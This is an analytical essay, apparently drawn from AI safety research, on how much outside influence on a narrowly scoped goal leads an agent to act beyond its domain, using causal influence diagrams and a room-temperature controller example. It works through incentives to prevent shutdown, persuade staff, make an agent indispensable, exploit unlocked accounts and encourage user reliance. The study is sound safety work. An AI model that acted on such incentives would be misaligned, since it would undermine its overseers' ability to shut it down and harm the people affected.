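# Goals confined to a leaky domain: how weak must outside influence be before an agent ignores it?

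## What it means for a goal's domain to leak

An agent (any person, program or machine that picks its actions to bring something about) might have a goal that concerns only a small part of the world, such as one room, one game or one laboratory. That part is the goal's domain. If nothing outside the domain that the agent could influence can affect its goal, the domain has causal closure. Such a goal looks safe, because the agent has no reason to interfere with anything outside the domain. Most real domains lack causal closure because outside events affect them, though only slightly or rarely. A domain that leaks in this way is weakly bounded. The open question is how weak the leak has to be before an agent with such a goal ignores the outside world.

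No established literature treats this question as a separate topic. Relevant arguments come from work on agent incentives, AI systems limited to a task, boxed agents, weakly coupled systems in engineering, and limited optimization, most of which addresses a different question.

For example, a controller's only goal might be to keep one room at 23 °C, with one point lost for every hour of the coming year that the room spends more than half a degree off. It can run a heater and a cooler, and it can message the building's staff when equipment fails. Its goal does not include the street, the city or the power company. But a power cut stops the heater, wind presses on the window, and somebody might move the room if it is a cabin on a building site. Each of these is an inbound path, a causal route from an outside variable to the utility the agent gets in its domain. The messages to the staff start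 an outbound path, a causal route from the agent's actions to an outside variable.

### How far one must look to check a goal

The room at 23 °C is Adam Shimi's example, from *Locality of goals* (2020). Shimi wanted to capture why some goals lead a system to tamper with its own sensors while others lead it to act on the world outside it. He proposes drawing a ball around the system, in some model of the world, and growing it until it contains everything needed to check whether the system has met its goal. Locality is the inverse of the smallest radius that suffices. "My sensor reads 23" is about as local as a goal can be. "The room is at 23 °C" is less local, and "nobody anywhere dies of cancer" is much less local. If the model includes time, the ball also extends into the past and future, so a goal about the next two seconds is more local than one about the next century.

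A more local goal is not necessarily safer, because a controller whose goal concerns only its sensor could achieve it by warming the sensor and letting the room freeze. Shimi himself points out that the more local a goal is, the more it encourages this kind of cheating.

Locality also doesn't account for outside influence on a goal's domain. We can check whether the room is at 23 °C by looking only at the room, but the power station forty kilometres away strongly affects what the thermometer will show an hour later. So a goal can be very local while its domain leaks badly. Shimi was asking what a goal is about, not what can disturb it, so this isn't a criticism.

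A commenter on Shimi's post comes closer, pointing out that "keep this room above 23 degrees" stops being a local goal if someone carries the room across the continent, or breaks it into four pieces and sends each to a different galaxy. For almost any goal about the environment, the worst-case distance has no limit. The scale would then have only two values, roughly zero for goals about the world and one for goals about the system's own inputs, outputs and internals. The commenter suggests adding a probability, so that the scale measures how far the system must look to know, with probability above p, that it has met its goal. Safety then depends on how much certainty the system will seek.

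If the room's controller settles for being 99% sure that its goal is met, it can glance at the thermometer. To be 99.9999% sure, it has to rule out a faulty sensor and a prankster warming the sensor with a hairdryer. If it requires full certainty, the domain has no edge. As the same commenter says of eating an ice cream, one could search everything within reach and still be fooled by a clever magician. The commenter was discussing how to check that a goal has been met, but the point plausibly extends to securing one, so that the smaller the risks the controller still bothers to remove, the farther out it has reason to act.

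According to another comment there, about abstraction, an agent whose goal concerns only things beyond some boundary around a variable needs to care only about the summary of that variable that gets across the boundary. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a goal inside the boundary. Everything outside matters only through a few narrow channels, and the leak is whatever comes through them. The power company affects the controller's goal only through the voltage at the socket, and the weather affects it only through the heat that passes through the walls.

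### Two tests on a diagram

We can describe these paths exactly with a causal influence diagram, which is a graph without loops whose arrows stand for causal influence. Decision nodes mark where the agent chooses, utility nodes hold the quantities it tries to maximize, and chance nodes cover everything else. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, shows what the agent observes before it chooses. In the room's diagram, arrows run from the controller's decision to the heater, from the heater to the temperature, and from the temperature to the utility. Arrows also run from the wind to the temperature and from the electricity supply to the heater. Information links run from the forecast and the last thermometer reading to the decision.

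*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proves exact graphical tests for two properties of a variable in such a diagram when the agent makes a single decision.

One measure is value of control, the amount the agent would gain if it could set the variable itself. Let V be the highest expected utility the agent can reach by its own actions, and V(X) the highest it can reach if it may also choose how the variable X responds to its causes. The gain is V(X) − V, and X has positive value of control when this is greater than zero. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) cites an earlier definition by Ross Shachter and David Heckerman, in which value of control is the most one should pay a wizard to control the variable optimally.

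To run the test, one first deletes every information link that carries nothing useful for the decision, then looks for a directed path from X to a utility node. Suppose the controller also receives the canteen menu. There is a path from the menu through the decision to the temperature, but an optimal controller ignores the menu, so its link is deleted and the path is removed. The link from the weather forecast stays, which makes the forecast's accuracy worth controlling even though the forecast affects the temperature only through the controller's decision. Inbound paths can run through the agent's own observations, and a designer who considers only physical connections may well miss them.

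A variable can have positive value of control even if the agent has no way to influence it. The controller would gain from controlling the wind, for example, but can't. In a later post for a wider audience, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of a man watering his lawn, who would benefit from controlling the weather but whose sprinkler has no effect on it.

The other property, the instrumental control incentive, adds this missing half. It is an agent's reason to influence a variable X that it can affect and that in turn affects its utility. The definition uses two hypothetical copies of the agent's decision, one that acts on the world only through X and one that acts in every other way. If the first copy's choice affects expected utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. The graphical test requires a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

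For anything outside the domain, that means a path from the agent's decision out to some variable X and a path from X back to the agent's utility. The proof in the 2021 paper shows why both are needed: without the first, X takes the same value whatever the agent does, and without the second, a change in X makes no difference to the score. A controller whose messages can get the staff to call the power company has both paths, so the diagram permits an incentive on the company's behaviour. Removing the messages and every other route to the company removes the incentive, even though the company still matters to the room as much as before.

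A scheme by Stuart Armstrong, which the 2019 paper analyses, depends on this. A question-answering system rewarded for correct predictions might gain by giving self-fulfilling answers. Armstrong's remedy is to toss a suitably biased coin after each question is asked, so that the inbound and outbound paths both exist over the system's life but never at the same time. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero whatever happens, which cuts the inbound path. On tails, the system is rewarded for accuracy but nobody reads the answer, which cuts the outbound path.

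If a goal's domain is causally closed, so that no outside variable the agent can reach has a path to its utility, then a theorem guarantees that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on anything outside. The theorem doesn't rule out side effects. The heater still draws current and warms the corridor. Everitt and colleagues note that all optimal policies may push a variable in a particular way even when the agent has no incentive to control it.

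### A path, but how strong?

The theorems establish which incentives a diagram admits. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one assignment of probabilities to the diagram produces it, which is true exactly when the path is present. The incentive can be of any size. A wire that carries the building's whole power supply and a draught that shifts the temperature by a thousandth of a degree both count as arrows.

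According to the 2021 paper's discussion, the results do not help with comparisons such as "the relative strength of different incentives". In the later post, Everitt and colleagues describe the graphical analysis of response incentives (which changes in the world an optimal agent would react to) as a binary distinction, and they leave quantifying an agent's degree of influence to future work.

The test can overstate the danger, as the 2019 paper acknowledges, because a path may create no incentive. But the paper also cites a 1995 result by Christopher Meek that almost all probability distributions on a graph produce the dependences the graph permits, and it says this would likely carry over to incentives. If so, an incentive of exactly zero is a coincidence, and one should expect even a faint path to create some incentive, though of unknown size.

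The diagram may also err in the opposite way, by leaving out arrows that exist in the world. The same paper mentions that the right sequence of button presses in a Super Mario game makes the machine run arbitrary code. A sensible designer would have left out the arrow from "jump" to the program that keeps the score.

*Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2023) notes that influence comes in degrees and lists candidates for the missing measure: channel capacity (how much information an agent's actions can carry to later events), performative power (how far a predictor can shift the people it makes predictions about) and power in Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step choice. These mostly concern how much an agent can affect the world, but the strength of a leak also depends on how much the world can affect the agent's goal.

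Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly keeps the test unchanged or measures something else. *MONA* (2025) applies the test to a training method in which an agent optimizes one step at a time. The agent has a control incentive on the present state and reward but not on later ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive on all of them. The result is still a yes or no for each variable. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) compares amounts of power. One option confers at least as much power as another if the first leaves open every probability distribution over outcomes that the second leaves open. This ordering doesn't assign numbers to amounts of power, and it can't rank many pairs of options.

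*The Veto Variable* (2026), on human override of AI systems, shows how coarse the path test is, since honest influence and manipulation both satisfy it. For the room, a polite request for a repair and a fabricated emergency would look the same on the diagram. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) has a graded quantity, an elasticity, but it measures how much an incentive that designers install in a running agent changes that agent's behaviour.

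Two related papers study goals and incentives, but neither measures the strength of a single inbound path. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how well the hypothesis that a system pursues a given utility function predicts the system's behavior, which is a property of the whole policy. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) is about changing incentive structures to meet qualitative and quantitative specifications.

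Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid* lists a function that computes value of control as a quantity in PyCID, a software library for influence diagrams. The function needs all the probabilities, though, and the graphical test was attractive because it could do without them. The literature mainly lacks an account of how an agent's behaviour changes as value of control shrinks. For leaks, the most important number is path strength, λ, which is the most that changing an outside variable can change expected utility in the domain.

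### How hard the agent searches

Whether a faint path gets used depends on the agent as well as the path, so we also need a measure of the agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), though as a foundation for a theory of intelligence. It uses the fraction of all possible outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it achieved. The score, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction. An outcome in the best quarter scores 2 bits, and an outcome in the best millionth scores about 20, because 2 to the 20th power is a little over a million.

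This version misleads for bounded goals. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin does not come up heads on its next flip. Half of all outcomes satisfy this goal, so the AI can score about one bit at most, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere (a shell of machinery around a star) to power its efforts to confirm that the coin is gone. The same problem arises with the room: if the temperature could fall anywhere in a forty-degree range, hitting a one-degree band scores about 5 bits, whether the controller adjusts a valve or takes over the power company.

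Yudkowsky also sketches a version over plans, which suits the question better. It measures how rare a plan's expected utility is among all the plans the agent could have followed. In this sense, optimization power is how thoroughly an agent searches its possible plans. If one in a million possible plans is of a certain kind, an agent that draws a million plans at random has about a 63% chance of finding at least one of that kind. Whether it then picks that plan depends on how much the plan gains over the others.

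The number of bits depends on what counts as a random plan. Another commenter's example is a village idiot who learns the password to an abandoned bank account and can then reach outcomes that Einstein never would. Logging in takes many bits if the random plans are random keystrokes, but hardly any if they are things that someone with the password might do. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says that solutions obvious to us seem to require little optimization. He also doubts that anyone could calculate exact values for most real problems. Anyone who quotes a figure in bits should therefore say what the agent already knows.

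### Small, seldom or hard to find

Calling a path "weak" can mean quite different things, and the room shows how they come apart.

The effect may be small. Suppose the neighbour has no hedge, and gusts push the room out of its band for ten seconds a day. Over a year the controller loses about one hour, or one point, that a hedge would have saved.

The path may rarely be open. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance each year of a ten-hour power cut, which a repair crew on standby would end at once. The crew makes no difference on most days, but its expected value is a tenth of ten hours, which is again one point. Even the moved room is a case of this kind, since a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing all 8,760 hours of the year is an expected loss of a little under one point.

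A path may also be faint because few plans reach it. Suppose the building's central heating plant could give this room priority and save it fifty hours a year, but only one command sequence in a million gets the plant to do so. The effect is large and available every day, but the controller would need about 20 bits of search to find such a sequence.

Neither expected utility nor λ distinguishes the hedge from the repair crew, but they differ when the agent gets new information. The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive is relative to what the agent observes before it decides. On a morning when the controller is warned that a power cut is certain, the crew is worth ten points, while the hedge is worth the same as before. A leak that is negligible on average can therefore be strong when the agent has such a warning. The heating plant has the largest λ, at fifty points. Its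 faintness is entirely on the outbound side, which λ does not measure, so a designer cannot infer from the high λ that the controller is likely to find the plant.

Writers on neighbouring questions disagree about which of these facts matters most. Some hold that any open path is too much, because a maximizer always takes the plan with the highest expected utility, however small the advantage, and so will use the path whenever doing so comes out ahead. Others hold that a weak path leaves a safety margin, a path strength below which an agent of stated ability would not act outside its domain because it would lose more than it gained. A third view is that designers should limit the search itself, so that the agent stops at a plan that is good enough or stays close to ordinary behaviour, and never reaches the plans that exploit the leak.

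## How much an agent gains by controlling a weakly connected variable

Anyone who knows λ can use a few lines of algebra to calculate an upper bound on what an agent could gain from an outside variable, whereas a diagram doesn't show how large the incentive is. Whether the agent acts depends on its chance of success and on what it would give up by trying.

### A ceiling on the gain

Utility runs from 0 to 1. For the controller, it is the fraction of the year's 8,760 hours that the room spends inside the temperature band, so one hour is worth a little over 0.0001. Let X be an outside variable, such as the building's ventilation setting. Let π be an inside policy, a rule for running the heater and the cooler that leaves X alone.

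E(π, x) is the expected utility when the controller follows policy π and something sets X to x. E(π) is the expected utility when nobody interferes and X takes each value x with its default probability p(x). V is the highest E(π) over all policies. The value of control is the highest E(π, x) over all policies and values of X, minus V. Path strength λ is the largest difference between E(π, x) and E(π, x′) for any single inside policy π and any two values x and x′.

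The value of control is then at most λ. Suppose the best combination is the policy π* with the setting x*. The controller could also follow π* without touching X, and then

E(π*) = Σ p(x) E(π*, x) ≥ Σ p(x) [E(π*, x*) − λ] = E(π*, x*) − λ.

The first step averages over the values X takes by default. The second uses the definition of λ, which implies that no setting of X can be worse than x* by more than λ. V is at least as high as E(π*), because V is the best the controller can do without controlling X. So E(π*, x*) exceeds V by at most λ.

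A slightly tighter bound is often more useful. Control gains nothing when X already has the value x*, so the gain is at most (1 − p(x*)) × λ. Controlling a variable with a large effect may therefore gain little if the variable nearly always has the right value anyway. For example, the ten-hour power cut with a one-in-ten chance has a path strength of ten hours, but preventing it gains at most one hour.

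The value of free control over X is at least zero, because an agent that can set X can also leave it alone. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives a more general form of this, in which the more powerful position always offers at least as much expected utility. Under a stricter definition of "more powerful", it offers strictly more, and an expected utility maximizer will choose that position.

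λ has to describe the whole run, because a leak that looks negligible in each round can add up. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an AI adviser's advice a fraction ε of the time, and shows that the value the person can still guarantee falls by at most ε/(1 − γ)². Here γ is the discount factor, the weight of each round relative to the one before. Oberman is measuring the person's loss, but he relies on a standard inequality that holds for any two processes, and so for an agent's score too. If an outside variable can shift the probabilities in each round by at most κ, and each round pays between 0 and 1, the total shifts by at most κ/(1 − γ)². Rescaled so that the total lies between 0 and 1, that is κ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, which makes roughly a hundred rounds count, a leak of 0.001 per round is compatible with a λ of 0.1.

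### Two assumptions, and a caretaker who breaks them

The proof assumes that X has a default distribution that the inside policy does not affect. It also assumes no confounding, meaning that X and the utility have no common cause, so the expected utility is the same whether X is observed at a given value or set to it. The first assumption is a case of the second, because if the policy affected X, the agent's actions would be a common cause of X and the utility.

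With confounding, the gain can exceed the ceiling even when the measured λ is zero. Suppose half the days are hot and half are cold, and the room is comfortable only if the building's vents are open on hot days and shut on cold ones. The caretaker does the reverse, and the heater and cooler are too weak to make up for it. To measure λ, someone locks the vents open for a year, then shut for a year. Each setting gives a comfortable room on half the days, so the measured λ is zero. But the room is never comfortable under the caretaker, so the controller would gain half a year of comfortable days by locking the vents either way, and a full year by opening and shutting them according to the weather.

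The half-year and the whole year correspond to two prices that Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, keep apart. The "value of do" is the most one should pay to fix a variable at its best single value. The value of control also allows for making the variable depend on its causes. (They add a third, the value of revelation, for merely learning that the variable took its best value. Choosing to pay no income tax is good news. Learning that you will pay none suggests you have lost your job.)

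Their forecast example shows how much the first two can differ. A firm must use a forecast to choose its inventory before it sees demand. Fixing the forecast at "highest demand" is worth nothing, because a forecast that never changes carries no information. Making the forecast track real demand can be worth as much as knowing demand in advance. An agent whose sensors or data feeds come from outside its domain is in the same position as the firm, and tests that hold the feed at one value and then another would miss most of what the agent could gain by controlling it.

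Shachter and Heckerman prove that the two values are equal if the variable has no causes in the model, or if its causes affect the outcome only through the variable itself. In either case, the upper bound applies to both.

Where it doesn't hold, one can define λ over rules instead of settings, as the largest difference in expected utility between any two rules for how X responds to its causes. X's default behavior is one of these rules, so the controller that follows π* and leaves X alone is again at most λ below the best combination, and the proof needs neither assumption. The drawback is that there are far more rules than settings. Two vent positions and ten kinds of weather give 2 settings but 1,024 rules. The figures below assume no confounding.

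### What the attempt costs

The upper bound on the gain assumes the agent already controls X. A real agent has to get control first, and may not be able to.

So let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and let c be what the attempt costs in the agent's own utility. If a failed attempt leaves X as it was, trying changes expected utility by q times the value of control, minus c. The agent should act outside its domain when

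q × value of control > c.

*Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (Matheson and Matheson, 2005) treats imperfect interventions more generally in terms of their "quality", of which a plain success probability is the simplest case. Since q is at most 1 and the value of control is at most λ, an attempt that itself lowers the agent's utility by λ or more is never worth making. Any claim that a weak path leaves a safety margin depends on this bound.

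Suppose control of the ventilation would gain the controller 0.001, or nearly nine hours a year. To get it, the controller must probe the building's network for days while neglecting the room, which loses it 0.01, or about 88 hours. Even if it were certain to succeed, it would end up 0.009 worse off, so it stays within its domain. Now suppose the controller could get control by sending one message to the right person, and the room would drift out of its band for about 53 minutes while it composed the message. It would lose 0.0001, for a net gain of 0.0009 if the message worked. The message needs a 10% chance of working to break even, so at 5%, where the expected gain is only 0.00005, the controller would again stay within its domain.

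The leak is equally strong in all of these cases, so λ is little help in predicting the agent's behaviour unless we also know what the agent must give up to control the variable.

What an agent gives up by pursuing a weakly connected variable also depends on what else it could do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an action's instrumental value as depending on costs, constraints and available alternatives, and compares two policies that differ in one action and then continue alike. On a freezing afternoon, a controller that spends an hour on messages heats the building badly for that hour. On a mild night the heater is off and the controller has nothing else to do, so it gives up almost nothing by spending the hour that way. A margin therefore has to hold at the moment when the agent gives up least, and an average over the year will overstate it. The paper adds that whether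 a trained system recognizes an incentive in the model and acts on it is a separate empirical question.

Oberman fully works out one such threshold, the point at which later gains outweigh an immediate loss. In his setup, an adviser earns a user's approval for each answer. It can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less useful one that makes the user rely on it more and so approve more later. In his numerical example, the second kind of answer lowers approval by 0.1 now and, for a user who starts with no reliance, raises it by 0.01 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, it takes fifteen later rounds to make up the loss. The best adviser therefore never encourages reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, which leave only fourteen after the first, but does in sessions of sixteen. If we count the user's habits as outside the adviser's domain (a reading that goes beyond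 Oberman's own question), the path from those habits to the adviser's score is the same in both cases, and only the session length differs.

An agent may also gain control of several variables in a single attempt. A building administrator's password, for example, might give it control of the ventilation, blinds, lifts and door locks. If each of a hundred variables has a path strength of 0.0001, whatever the others are doing, controlling all of them is worth at most 0.01, and the agent has to obtain the password only once. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines value of control for sets of variables, which covers such cases. Testing variables one at a time can miss their joint effect, even when each test is correct. If two power lines feed the building and either is enough to run the heater, cutting one changes nothing while the other works. Each line then looks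 irrelevant, although cutting both would stop the heater.

### Openings the agent can see

A path might be open with probability 0.001 and worth 0.3 when open. For example, a contractor might leave a maintenance account unlocked in one year out of a thousand, and in that year the controller could use it to fix a fault that spoils 30% of its hours. If the controller tries the account without knowing whether it is unlocked, the average gain is 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003. If the controller loses 0.01 by trying, the attempt isn't worth making.

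An agent that can see the opening compares 0.3 with 0.01 and acts. The ceiling still holds, but it applies separately to each possible observation, with λ conditioned on that observation. Before it looks, the agent expects to gain only 0.001 × (0.3 − 0.01) = 0.00029 from being able to watch for the opening. Decision analysts call this the value of information, the most an agent should give up to observe something before deciding. If watching means giving up more than that, the agent won't watch. If it means giving up nothing, about a thousand out of a million copies of the controller will find the account open and use it.

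The agent gives up 0.01 to act and gains 0.3 if the account is open, so it will act once the chance that the account is open exceeds one in thirty. A warning sign that is wrong nine times out of ten is enough to make it act, because the chance is then one in ten.

The yes-or-no definitions already handle this correctly. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) counts a control incentive as present if it appears in at least one situation the agent could face, however improbable. Averaging λ over all situations loses this information, so a designer who wants a margin needs the largest λ over the observations the agent might make. That maximum will often be far larger than the average, and here it is a thousand times as large.

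### Small compared with what

Utility has no absolute scale. An agent makes the same choices if we multiply all its utilities by 20 or add a constant to them. Putting utility between 0 and 1 fixes the numbers, but they then depend on a worst outcome that may never occur. Suppose the room's controller never scores below 0.95 in practice. Someone could reasonably relabel 0.95 as 0 and keep 1 as 1. The ventilation leak would then grow from 0.001 to 0.02, and the utility lost by probing the network from 0.01 to 0.2, but the controller would behave as before. Relabelling doesn't change the ratio of gain to loss, so we should report that ratio.

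A leak also matters more to the agent as its other problems go away. Suppose outside events ruin 0.1% of the controller's hours whatever it does, while its failures inside the room become rarer. If the two kinds of failure don't overlap, the share of failures caused by outside events grows as follows.

| Failures from inside | Failures from outside | Outside share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | about 2% |
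| 1% | 0.1% | about 9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | about 91% |

The leak is the same in every row, and removing it would gain 0.001 each time. The controller in the last row therefore does not have 45 times as strong an incentive to fix the outside as the controller in the first.

The gain from working inside does shrink as the controller improves. Suppose acting outside mainly uses effort that could have gone into reducing failures inside. In the first row, that effort might remove a fifth of the inside failures, a gain of 0.01, and the controller does better to work inside. In the last row, perfect work inside could gain only another 0.0001, while the same effort outside could gain ten times that. These two forgone gains are the costs from the ventilation case, so a controller can cross the threshold for acting outside just by getting good at its job. This holds only for effort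 that would have gone into further improvement. If the controller has to neglect maintenance that keeps inside failures low, it still loses a lot by acting outside.

### Gain and harm

λ limits what the agent can get from an outside variable, but not what its actions do to anyone else. A controller that gains 0.0009 by rescheduling the ventilation may ruin a paper archive two floors up, and its utility would be the same if the archive had survived.

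Shachter and Heckerman retell a horror story in which a man wishes for wealth on a monkey's paw and receives it through the death of his son. They use it to explain what they call a direct intervention, one whose effects all run through the variable it targets. The man's wish was not a direct intervention, and he suffers from its side effect because he cares about his son. To an agent with a goal about one room, a side effect like that matters only if it reaches the room through some inbound path.

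Carey has a separate concept for effects of this sort, the impact incentive. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable more than some set distance from where a baseline policy would leave it, whether or not the agent gains from the movement. In the graphical test, the agent's decision must have a path to the variable and a path to the utility, but the variable needs no path to the utility. So an agent whose domain has causal closure, with a λ of zero for everything outside, can still have an impact incentive on the whole neighbourhood. Carey's example is a video recommender. The most persuasive videos might also be the ones that users already prefer to click on, in which case the system changes people's opinions without getting any extra clicks from the change.

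Whether an agent seeks an outcome or merely causes it can depend on how we draw the diagram. Carey describes a Q-learner, a program that learns a score for each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest score. If we treat the whole program as an agent that pursues reward, it has an instrumental control incentive on the future state of its surroundings. If we treat only the action-picking part as the agent, with the learned score as its goal, the future state becomes a side effect. Since the program behaves the same way under both descriptions, a low λ on a diagram is weak evidence about harm.

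One remedy is to penalize the agent for moving outside variables away from a baseline. Carey notes that this gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on those variables, because their state now affects its score. If the penalty for a cold corridor can reach 0.2, the corridor has a path strength of 0.2, and the controller has reason to stop other people from opening the corridor windows. Designers sometimes want this, as in Carey's example of a recommender that suppresses content from politically motivated video-makers to protect its users' opinions. But the penalty brings the outside variables into the agent's domain. Carey also discusses an alternative, a path-specific objective, under which the agent chooses as if it could not influence the sensitive variable. This removes the incentive but allows the variable to drift, and it protects only variables that are robust to unintentional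 influence.

Oberman shows that a fixed cap on how often a person follows the adviser limits the value that the person can no longer guarantee from the current position, but not the harm accumulated from past steering. His example has a bad state that nobody can leave. If the person follows one message in a thousand and each message followed leads to the bad state, the chance of being there is 63% after a thousand rounds and over 99% after five thousand.

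### An off switch is an inbound path

People outside the domain can often turn the agent off. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the building's staff will switch off the controller this year, and that this would reduce its utility by 0.9, so the switch has a path strength of 0.9. The controller would gain 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 by preventing the switch from being used, nine times the gain from controlling the ventilation. So a designer who adds an off switch to a nearly sealed domain for safety may have added the strongest leak in the system.

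Because of the switch, things that affect the chance of shutdown also matter to the agent. If a bad report from an auditor would raise that chance from 1% to 3%, the report has a path strength of 0.018, even though auditors have nothing to do with temperature.

On the other hand, the switch gives the controller more to lose by acting outside its domain. If meddling with the ventilation would raise the chance of shutdown by two percentage points, the controller would lose 0.018 in expectation to gain 0.001. Meddling with the switch itself is riskier still. Suppose a successful attempt rules out shutdown and a failed one guarantees it. Shutdown loses the controller 0.9 either way, and its probability is 1% if the controller does nothing, so the controller should try only if the chance of failure is below 1%.

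This deterrent disappears when the agent can predict the shutdown. If the controller reads a message that schedules its removal for Friday, it loses nothing extra by trying and failing, so an attempt with a 5% chance of success is now worth 0.045. The agent might also avoid shutdown without touching the switch, by talking the staff out of using it or by making itself so indispensable that they no longer want to. Carey rules out the second tactic with a condition called caution, which requires that people can always shut the agent down without ending up worse off.

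Designers can instead try to cut the inbound path. Under utility indifference, one of the methods Carey reviews, an agent that gets a shutdown instruction receives a compensating reward, so that it scores the same either way. In the example, the controller would receive 0.9 on shutdown. The reward has to be accurate. If the designers set it at 0.95, shutdown becomes 0.05 better than carrying on, and the controller gains 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.05, by causing it. This incentive to cause shutdown is more than five times as large as the incentive to prevent it that the designers set out to remove.

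An agent that is exactly compensated has no stake in whether it gets the instruction, so it has no reason to obstruct the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to avoid building other agents that ignore it. Carey describes a later version, causal indifference, in which the agent plans as though something independent of it would set the instruction. This gives the agent a reason to be ready to obey, but still no reason to tell the staff what they need to know to use the switch well.

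## The view that any open path is too much

Someone who thinks every open path is dangerous holds that only causal closure makes a domain safe. They can accept that an attempt to control an outside variable is never worth making if the agent must give up λ or more to make it. But they can still deny that this helps much, because some attempts may require the agent to give up nothing, and then any gain is reason enough to act.

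### A cauldron that is never certainly full

In Disney's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry on a wiki about AI alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed, retells the story with a goal limited in scope, time and maximum score. The broomstick has until 1 pm to fill one cauldron, and its utility reaches its maximum of 1 once the cauldron is at least 90% full.

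The broomstick maximizes expected utility, which here is the probability that the cauldron is full. When the cauldron looks full, that probability is high but below 1, because a camera may be faulty or a memory chip may have stored the wrong thing. Arbital cites Cromwell's rule, the principle that one should never be completely certain of a matter of fact. Another bucket raises the probability slightly, so the broomstick prefers to pour it, and the same reasoning applies to the next bucket.

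Suppose there is a 1% chance that the cauldron isn't full, and each round of pouring and checking removes nine tenths of the remaining chance. The rounds add 0.009 to expected utility, then 0.0009, then 0.00009, and so on. The cap on utility keeps the total gain below 0.01, but it doesn't limit the effort. A maximizer carries out as many rounds as it can, because each one raises expected utility.

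Arbital's argument is about which goals an AI can finish, but it also applies to leaks. Once the controller of the 23 °C room has tuned its heater, the remaining risk comes from power cuts, storms and lorries that might hit the wall. Each is an inbound path, perhaps a very weak one. If the controller can make any of them less likely without giving anything up, it prefers to. Doubts about its own thermometer can also lead it to seek spare ones outside the room.

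Arbital adds that a bounded top-level goal isn't enough if a process inside the system has an open-ended goal, such as improving memory efficiency as far as possible. A designer might measure λ correctly for the room's temperature but overlook a component that can pursue its own goal better with every extra server in the building.

### What the extra effort costs

The argument works only if the agent gives up nothing it values by making extra effort. The broomstick's utility function has no term for water, labour or the state of the floor. This makes c zero in the rule that an agent should act when q × value of control > c, so any chance of any gain is enough reason to act.

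But the utility function alone doesn't make c zero, because effort can reduce the chance of success. Another bucket might knock the cauldron over, or a flood might bring Mickey with an axe before 1 pm. If another bucket has a one-in-a-million chance of tipping the cauldron and a one-in-ten-million chance of making up a shortfall, a maximizer doesn't add it.

A defender of the argument can answer that the broomstick could do things other than pour, such as look again, fit a second camera or stand guard. In Arbital's telling it also repairs itself and builds helpers, and helpers can work outside while the broomstick stays at the cauldron. So the premise can be weaker than "all effort is free". It only has to say that at least one outside action has benefits for the agent that outweigh its drawbacks. This is plausible for an agent with many options, and hard for a designer to rule out, but it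 is an assumption about the options and doesn't follow from the goal.

Arbital's own remedy is for the broomstick to accept any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95 instead of looking for the best one.

### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* argues that safety shouldn't rest on the hope that an agent will never find the easy plan. His test is to imagine that the AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome by choosing it. If it would then do harm, the design has a bug, even if nobody expects the AI to become that powerful. Similarly, if NASA's engineers discovered that an alignment of four planets would crash their code and blow up the rocket, they would fix the code, even if no such alignment were due for a century.

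Yudkowsky's reason is that we can't be very confident about the limits of an advanced agent's power or how quickly it might gain more. His first line of defence is a design that doesn't try to send unapproved signals. He would still put the computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, as a second. He also counts the search for a harmful plan as a bug, even if the designers expect it to find nothing. Even a faint inbound path gives an agent some reason to look for ways to use it, which an agent in a closed domain wouldn't have.

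No safety margin passes the test, because a margin holds only for an agent of a specified ability. As the agent's ability grows without limit, q approaches 1 and c approaches 0, so control eventually becomes worth pursuing if it has any positive value.

Taken literally, the test doesn't fit the cauldron argument. An omniscient broomstick would know that the cauldron was full, so it would gain nothing from adding another bucket. An omnipotent one could make the cauldron full directly, without using anything outside it. It would be dangerous because it wouldn't care whether the workshop flooded, but that danger doesn't depend on the strength of a leak. The broomstick that keeps pouring is powerful enough to act with little effort but still unsure of the result. For leaks, the useful version of the test is therefore whether the agent stays safe at every level of ability on the way to omnipotence.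 Yudkowsky's wording allows this, since he wants the agent to stay harmless whatever capability or knowledge it gains.

In the discussion under the Arbital entry, a commenter whom another participant calls Paul, probably the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, asks whether an AI made of many subsystems must stay safe if one of them becomes omniscient while the others don't. He thinks this would be nice to have but ambitious, and that its usefulness depends on how plausible such large gaps between subsystems are. When "we can say relatively precisely what kind of differential is small enough", he isn't persuaded by the possible objection that if a design fails at a large enough gap, we have no reason to think the real gap is small enough.

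The reply to Yudkowsky is that the AI should detect when one subsystem gets too far ahead of another, and then limit that subsystem or shut down. But whoever builds the detector also has to specify how large a gap is too large. The disagreement is then mostly about whether the system enforces that limit or its designers merely expect the gap to stay within it. Christiano's point, if it is his, concerns subsystems. Applying it to leaks would require stating how able an agent must be before a leak of a given strength is worth using, and then making sure the agent stays below that level. If the stated level is a guess, Yudkowsky's objection applies again.

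### Two halves that never meet

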